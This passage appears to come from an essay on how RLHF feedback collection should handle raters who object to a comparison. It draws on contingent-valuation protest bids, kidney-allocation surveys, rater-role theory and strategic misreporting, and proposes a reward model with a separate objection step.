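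McElfresh and colleagues conclude that the better indecision models describe people's choices more accurately than the standard one, even when nobody can flip a coin. Part of that advantage may come from the researchers' decision to limit the weight on each trait to between −1 and 1. In the two difference models, A's score is u(A) − u(B) and B's is the reverse, so a difference of 1 in value becomes a difference of 2 in score. Under the same limit, these two models could therefore represent stronger preferences than the others. In the forced group, both had a typical fit of −0.47 (higher is better), while the standard, both-poor and both-good models all had −0.55 or −0.56, which is the kind of pattern the limit would produce.

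The researchers also tried to predict the responses of groups. When they trained on 100 people and tested on everyone in the coin group, the neural network did best, giving a typical probability of 46 per cent to the actual response, against 42 per cent for the small-difference model. When they trained and tested on only 20 people, the both-good model reached 42 per cent, but the network fell to 21 per cent because a flexible model needs far more answers than one survey group supplies.

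None of the five reasons is an objection to the question, and a coin flip may not be one either. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that some people flip because they think chance is the fair way to choose between two patients. These people have answered the question by recommending a lottery. Others may flip to avoid responsibility for the decision, which is closer to an objection. A separate button for declining would help tell the two groups apart, since someone who wants a lottery would have no reason to press it.

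### What twenty interviews add

All of these models assume that a person has stable values and combines them in a fixed way. To check this, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States about similar kidney decisions and asked them to explain their reasoning (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*).

Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules for a patient's traits. For example, a person might ignore drinking up to a certain level and count it heavily above that. The value formula in McElfresh and colleagues' study has one weight per trait, so it would give every drink the same effect. The model might then misclassify a firm rule as indecision or noise.

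Four people changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of some judgments and noted that more information about the patients might change their decisions. Someone who wants to know more before choosing may be objecting to the terms of the question, but would probably choose a coin flip if the form offered one. None of the five formulas has a term for missing information.

Keswani and colleagues also found that 17 of the 20 wanted AI used cautiously in this area, with substantial human oversight. Pairwise choices would not have recorded that view. The sample is too small to estimate how common these patterns are, but it shows that a model can predict many of a person's choices and still misrepresent how they made them.

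### Why an objection is not a tie

Reward models can already include ties. One standard formula sets

P(tie) = ν / (ν + exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2))

where d is the difference between the scores of A and B, and ν (nu) determines how common ties are. Ties are most likely when d is zero, because the formula assumes that people call a tie when the replies are close in value.

A developer who records objections as ties therefore pulls the scores closer together. Of the hundred raters, 36 prefer A, 24 prefer B and 40 object. If the model, fitted to other comparisons, predicts ties on a fifth of evenly matched pairs (ν = 0.5), treating the 40 objections as ties gives a score gap of 0.30, compared with 0.41 if the developer deletes them.

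The kidney votes show that the formula can fail even for ordinary indecision. On one question, 54 of the 60 people in the forced group chose the same patient, yet 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so. On another, the forced group split 42 to 18, but only nine people flipped the coin. A tie model that estimated the gap from the forced votes would predict more flips on the second question.

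One possible explanation is that people agreed about a difference they considered trivial. McElfresh and colleagues report that when two patients differed by only one drink a week, participants who had to choose a patient overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin instead preferred to do so. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, such agreement implies a large gap in value. These people may have seen the patients as nearly equal, as the tie model assumes, but we could not tell that from forced votes alone.

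### A reward model with an outcome for objecting

The simplest way to add objections to a reward model is to copy the both-poor formula and give objecting a score of its own next to those of A and B. But objections would then become rare whenever the replies were good. The rater who thinks nobody should send a message to frighten a former partner would object however well someone wrote it. The proposal below therefore puts the objection in a separate first step:

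P(object) = 1 / (1 + exp(−o))

P(A) = (1 − P(object)) / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + t)))

P(B) = 1 − P(object) − P(A)

Here o is the strength of the objection, which is the sum of how contentious the prompt is, the effect of the terms (such as a promise not to train on the answer), and the rater's own tendency to object. The rater's taste, t, shifts the comparison towards one kind of reply, such as one that declines the request. The model estimates the correlation between taste and the tendency to object, as a selection model estimates ρ.

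The model differs from deletion only because of that correlation. If the correlation is zero, the calculation separates into two unrelated parts. One predicts who will object, and the other is an ordinary reward model trained on the people who answered, with the same scores as if the developer had deleted the objections. Adding an "object" option to the training formula therefore doesn't by itself correct for the objectors' absence.

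If the correlation is not zero, the developer can average over the tastes of all raters, including those who objected. If objectors tend to prefer replies that decline, the raters who answer will favour complying replies more than raters as a whole do, and the model will lower the scores of complying replies to compensate.

The both-poor formula is still useful in the second step, for raters who accept the comparison but find both replies bad. A "both are bad" button would get its own score, λ, alongside r(A) and r(B). If λ is zero, about 9 per cent of these raters would press the button when the replies score 2 and 1, and about 67 per cent would when they score −1 and −2. The two cases would look the same in ordinary comparisons, which depend only on the gap between the scores, so the button adds the natural zero that those comparisons lack.

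Estimating these models requires data that ordinary collections often lack. The form has to record objections separately from ties and from "both are bad". Each rater needs an identifier and many comparisons, because a single response can't show both what a rater prefers and how likely they are to object. Raters should also see several pairs of replies to the same prompt, so that the third-reply test can separate objections to the prompt from complaints about the replies.

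Most importantly, the developer has to randomly vary something that affects whether raters object but not which response they prefer, such as the reminder that they may decline. Otherwise the estimated correlation will depend on the assumed shape of the curves, as it did in the wetland survey. The developer should do this across many prompts, because three to five raters per pair are too few to show how objectors differ on any single comparison.

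The developer can also use the reminder to test the model, by training one version on the raters who saw it and predicting the votes of the raters who did not. In the earlier example, deletion would predict a 64 per cent share for A in the second group, but the real share is 60. If the model with an objection step comes reliably closer to the real share than deletion does across many prompts, it has learned something about people who would otherwise have declined. If it does no better than deletion, the developer has no reason to trust its estimates for the raters who decline in both groups.

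## Whether an objection should count as a preference

An analyst who deletes objectors' answers, fills them in or models them separately treats the objection as hiding a preference. Some economists think this is a mistake, because the objection is part of what the respondent prefers.

### The case for leaving protests out

The case for excluding the eagle watcher's $0 has three premises:

- The purpose of the survey is to measure what the eagles are worth to people.
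- Her $0 reports what she thinks of pricing them.
- An estimate of one thing should not include reports of another.

If all three are true, her answer doesn't belong in the average, because it measures something different from the other answers. Jorgensen and colleagues explain that researchers remove protests because they assume protests don't indicate people's true values.

Even then, the premises show only that her $0 doesn't measure the eagles' value, not that the average of the remaining bids applies to her. Halstead and colleagues found that nobody can know in advance whether that average would be too high or too low.

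### Valuing a good or valuing a policy

Halstead and colleagues quote the economists McGuirk, Stephenson and Taylor, who regard protest bids as legitimate because respondents are "essentially valuing a proposed policy, not just a commodity". On this view, respondents to the eagle survey are valuing the tax and the nest protection together, as they would in a referendum, so a zero is accurate from someone who dislikes the tax more than she likes the protection.

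The economist Alan Randall gave this view a theoretical basis in the 1980s, in a chapter of *Valuing Environmental Goods*, by Cummings, Brookshire and Schulze. He argued that a respondent considers the value of the good, the rule the agency uses to decide whether to provide it, and the rule that sets what she pays. Replacing a tax with a fee should therefore change people's answers, and a method whose results stayed the same would be "misleading and uninformative".

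Randall was replying to critics who saw such changes as a sign of bias, not discussing protest zeros. He also noted that the standard economic model for valuing things like clean air includes only the value of the good. His account explains why a zero can be a sensible answer to the survey, but it doesn't make that zero a measure of what eagles are worth.

Halstead and colleagues reply that a researcher may want to measure only the value of the good, and may describe a tax just to make the question realistic. In that case, they say, protest bids are not legitimate zeros. Suppose a company's oil spill has killed the eagles, and a court wants to know what the public lost. The company will pay, and nobody will collect the tax described in the survey, so a respondent's hatred of taxes is irrelevant to the damages, though it would matter in a county vote.

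Lindsey (1994), in *Market Models, Protest Bids, and Outliers in Contingent Valuation*, uses a survey about stormwater programmes in Baltimore County to argue that analysts should decide whether they are modelling a private market or a political one, and treat protests accordingly. By this rule, an analyst who presents a survey as a vote can't then delete some of the "no" votes as protests.

### People who object and still pay

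Jorgensen and Syme dispute the premise that a protest reflects something different from an ordinary bid. They used surveys about stormwater pollution in four Australian state capitals, and measured protest beliefs among all respondents, including those who agreed to pay. They found that people's attitude towards paying was a better predictor of their willingness to pay than the price was. Ordinary bids therefore also reflect an attitude towards paying. Removing protesters would have skewed the sample towards richer households and people who favour paying.

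Mørkbak and colleagues agree that evidence of protest beliefs among people who offer to pay is a strong argument against removing protesters. Suppose two neighbours each value a clean-up at $30, and both think the water company should pay for it. One bids $10 anyway and the other bids nothing. Deleting the zero bid removes one neighbour from the data and leaves the other's bid $20 too low.

However, if everyone bids less because of their beliefs about who should pay, the ordinary bids aren't a clean measure of the good's value either. This finding is a strong argument against deleting only the zero bids, but a weak one for treating those zeros as values. A consistent analyst would either accept all the bids as judgments of the policy or estimate how much these beliefs affect each one.

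Objections can also give some information about the good being valued. Jorgensen and colleagues asked people in northern Wisconsin about biodiversity, water quality, wolves and Native American spearfishing. Protest beliefs varied with the subject, and respondents were less inclined to see personal rights as an issue for wolves than for the other three. If people were objecting only to being asked for money, their objections should have been much the same for every subject.

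### A refusal to sell

The philosopher Mark Sagoff criticised contingent valuation in *Some Problems with Environmental Economics* (1988). According to Halstead and colleagues, he interprets protest zeros as "refusals to sell". An owner who turns down every offer for her family's house has not said that it is worth nothing, and it would make no sense to record the average price on her street as hers. On this reading, an analyst invents a price that the eagle watcher declined to give, whether he keeps her $0 or replaces it with $25.

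Halstead and colleagues note that if Sagoff is right, better survey design can do little to reduce protests. Jorgensen and Syme likewise expect changes to the survey to help with objections to details such as the payment vehicle, but perhaps not with objections to the idea of paying.

Sagoff distinguishes what people want as consumers from what they think, as citizens, that society should do. *The Indifference Curve*, an article on valuation surveys, describes the argument that bids people make for their reasons as citizens are useless in economic analysis. It also reports that Sagoff later saw a possible role for surveys when a community is working out common norms and values. The people deciding about the nests could then consider the eagle watcher's objection as an argument about how to decide, without converting it into dollars.

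### What raters are for

The answer to the survey dispute depends on what the researcher wants to learn, and the same is true of feedback data. A developer might employ raters to apply a set standard, to stand in for users, or to speak for the public. Coyne (2026) distinguishes similar roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calling them extension, evidence and authority.

If raters serve as an extension of the developer, they apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider, and the developer can overrule them freely. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences and selected raters partly for agreeing with them. If raters serve as a source of evidence, they supply information about a fact, such as a safe dose of a medicine, or about what a community believes or prefers.

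On the authority view, raters have some right to decide, like a small legislature. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone rater has this right. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions.

Coyne does not discuss raters who reject the question, but his distinctions suggest how a developer could treat them.

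| Rater's role | What an objection may show | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the developer's standard (extension) | The standard is unclear or doesn't fit the case | Leave it out of the scores and review the standard |
| Report on a fact (evidence) | The question assumes something false or has no right answer | Check the rater's reason |
| Stand in for users (evidence) | Some users would want neither reply | Report the share of objectors next to the scores |
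| Speak for the public (authority) | Some of the public want a different outcome, or a different way of deciding | Count it, and keep the rater in the pool |

Coyne argues that a developer can't combine extension with authority. If it removes raters for disagreeing with it, it has no basis for saying that its raters represent the public. He also warns that a developer may advertise its raters' independence while keeping control, so that they appear to share responsibility for harm. Deleting objections could add to that impression, because everyone left in the data would seem to have accepted the question.

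Coyne mainly recommends splitting rating into separate qualities and designing a different procedure for each. He would leave tone mostly to the developer, settle medical accuracy by evidence, and give the public authority over how an assistant handles political controversy. The same person could therefore have several roles in one comparison.

### Three raters who object

A rater who is asked which of two programs works may object to the pay. If he tests both and picks the one that works, his objection hasn't affected his answer, so he has not rejected the question and his choice should count like anyone else's. If he clicks at random in protest, the developer should drop his clicks, because they contain no information about the code.

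The case for exclusion is strongest here. Randall's reply doesn't apply, because a rater's pay is not part of what users receive the way a tax is part of a conservation policy. The complaint may still be justified, but it should go to whoever sets the pay.

Another rater sees a request for help finding out where an ex-girlfriend has moved. Both replies explain how to do it, and he objects that either would help a stalker. This objection should not be excluded, because it is about the replies themselves. The developer should record it as a low mark for both. If the guidelines already forbid helping stalkers, he has applied them correctly; otherwise, he has found a gap in them.

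It matters little whether other raters agree with the one who objects. Coyne notes that people in the right position can often anticipate harms that outsiders miss, which is a reason to use varied raters when judging harm. If four out of five raters treat the request as a routine question about public records, the developer should reread the prompt before relying on the majority.

A third rater sees the question "Why did the government let crime double?" and two replies that list causes. He objects that crime did not double. The developer can look this up, and if the rater is right, both replies are misleading no matter how many raters prefer one of them.

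Suppose instead that the user asks why the government "abandoned" small towns. Crime figures or budgets can't settle whether the word is fair, though they may be relevant. If the raters are a representative group with authority to decide, the objection should count as a vote for a reply that questions the premise, and the form should offer one. Coyne points out that few datasets are representative, because annotation is expensive and relies heavily on crowdworkers. With an ordinary pool of raters, the objection is a sign that the premise is contested. The developer then has to consult a representative group, or decide itself and take responsibility for the decision.

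Giving the public authority also creates the risk that a majority will vote to have an assistant withhold a fact. Coyne's example of political controversy is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He assigns that decision to the public, even though the question of who won has a factual answer. The risk is smaller if the public decides only whether the assistant raises the subject, and evidence alone determines what it says about the result.

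### Sending objections to the people who write the guidelines

An objection that doesn't belong in the score can still be useful, because it may show what is wrong with the task. Two surveys about the Seto Inland Sea, an enclosed sea in western Japan, illustrate this. *Long-term evolution of preferences for conservation projects in the Seto Inland Sea* (Uehara, Tsuge and Ota, 2018) compares answers from 1998 and 2015 about restoring coastlines, conserving seagrass beds and protecting natural shores through a national trust. Each survey asked people to make a single payment, between 500 and 30,000 yen, into a new local fund.

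The share of protests rose from 26 to 41 per cent for the coastline project, from 22 to 39 per cent for seagrass, and from 19 to 38 per cent for the trust. The table shows the reasons that people living away from the coast gave for protesting against the coastline project. The figures are approximate shares of all such respondents, calculated from the published percentages.

| Reason | 1998 | 2015 |
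|---|---|---|
| Supports the project but opposes contributing to a fund | 6% | 11% |
| Supports the project but doesn't feel personally responsible for funding it | 10% | 22% |
| Opposes the programme itself | 9% | 7% |
| Distrust of the survey, too little information, or confusion | 2% | Under 1% |

Opposition to the programme itself barely changed, while objections to the fund and to personal responsibility roughly doubled. Average willingness to pay among people who did not protest was fairly stable. The only statistically significant change was a 17 per cent rise in what non-coastal residents would pay for seagrass, possibly because a large seagrass bed had been destroyed between the surveys.

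Uehara and colleagues advise policymakers to reconsider how they collect the money and who should pay, or risk unexpected opposition when a project begins. Some respondents had suggested using tax revenue, and others had suggested charging the companies and municipalities that had damaged the coast. An analyst who deleted the protests would have concluded that the projects were about as welcome as before.

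The increase in protest may partly reflect a change in who answered. Between the surveys, personal access to the internet in Japan rose from 13 to 83 per cent, and part-time workers, unemployed people and housewives together rose from 3 to 36 per cent of the sample. The values may also be less stable than they look, because they describe only the 74 per cent who did not protest against the coastline project in 1998 and the 59 per cent who did not in 2015. If people who cared least about the coast had started protesting, the average among the rest could have held steady while the average for everyone fell.

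A developer could use objections in the same way. Suppose it adds a rule that replies to grieving users must include practical advice, and raters then object to 15 per cent of comparisons about bereavement, up from 4 per cent. The scores from raters who still answer might not change. To test whether the rule caused the increase, the developer could withdraw it for a random half of the raters and see whether they object less often than the other half.

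Objections should go to someone who can act on them. The people who select prompts can deal with false premises, and guideline writers can reconsider a criterion. A complaint about how the company will use the data needs to reach managers who can change that use.

Recording objections separately also protects the reward model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a reward model can pick up undesirable tendencies from preference labels without any sign of what caused them. If a developer never recorded which refusals were protests, it would have trouble removing their effect later.

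Sending objections elsewhere may become a way to ignore them. At the Argentine company that Miceli and Posada studied, workers' concerns hardly ever reached the client. A developer can reduce this risk by telling raters what it changed in response, or why it changed nothing. But if the developer has given raters authority, passing on their objections is not enough, because the people who wrote the guidelines could still overrule them.

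### Raters with an agenda

If objections affect the outcome, some raters will have a reason to object insincerely. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer reply A and 40 prefer reply B, and the developer makes the assistant avoid any topic to which at least a fifth of raters object. B's supporters would rather the assistant say nothing than give reply A. If they answer honestly, A wins, but if 20 of them object, the assistant avoids the topic. They would gain nothing by misreporting in a simple majority vote between A and B.

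But ignoring objections would not make raters honest. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) proves that under existing methods, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can ruin the result by faking a strong preference about a feature nobody cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any method that makes honesty the best strategy for each of k raters may deliver only 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth with ten raters. They propose a method based on medians that comes close to making honesty the best strategy and performs much better, but only under extra conditions. These results concern worst cases in a mathematical model, so they don't show how often real raters misreport.

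How much raters can gain depends on the rule for combining their answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters act strategically once they understand that rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore treats feedback collection as something to design with incentives in mind.

Randall made the same point about surveys. Suppose everyone would pay an equal share of a project's cost, and the project goes ahead if the average stated value exceeds that share. If nine people report an average of $20 and a tenth values the project at $30, her honest answer makes the overall average $21. By claiming $120, she can raise it to $30. A yes-or-no vote at a stated cost removes the incentive to exaggerate. Randall concluded that researchers can prevent manipulation without hiding a survey's influence on policy, and that this influence gives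 people a reason to answer carefully.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers an idealised case of RLHF in which raters can misreport which reply they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. It concludes that training then approaches a voting rule that nobody can gain by manipulating. This suggests limiting how much weight a rater can give to an objection, for example by counting it once per topic however often they press the button.

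A developer can also let objections trigger a review instead of a fixed outcome. If a rater objects that a request comes from a stalker, a reviewer can read the prompt to check that claim, which may be correct even if the rater had an ulterior motive. An objection without a checkable reason would carry less weight.

Reviewing reasons works less well when raters speak for the public, because the reviewer would be overruling the people who are supposed to decide. In that case, the developer could ask a new random sample whether the assistant should discuss the topic at all, and follow the majority. If campaigners hold 20 of the 100 places in the original pool but make up 2 per cent of the public, a new sample of 100 would include about two. Majority rule would also stop B's 40 supporters from blocking the topic on their own.

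A majority rule would also stop a sincere minority from blocking a reply. That may be acceptable for a political topic, but in the stalking case the one rater who notices the danger would be outvoted. The developer therefore needs a separate process for warnings about harm, in which a single well-founded objection is enough to stop a reply.
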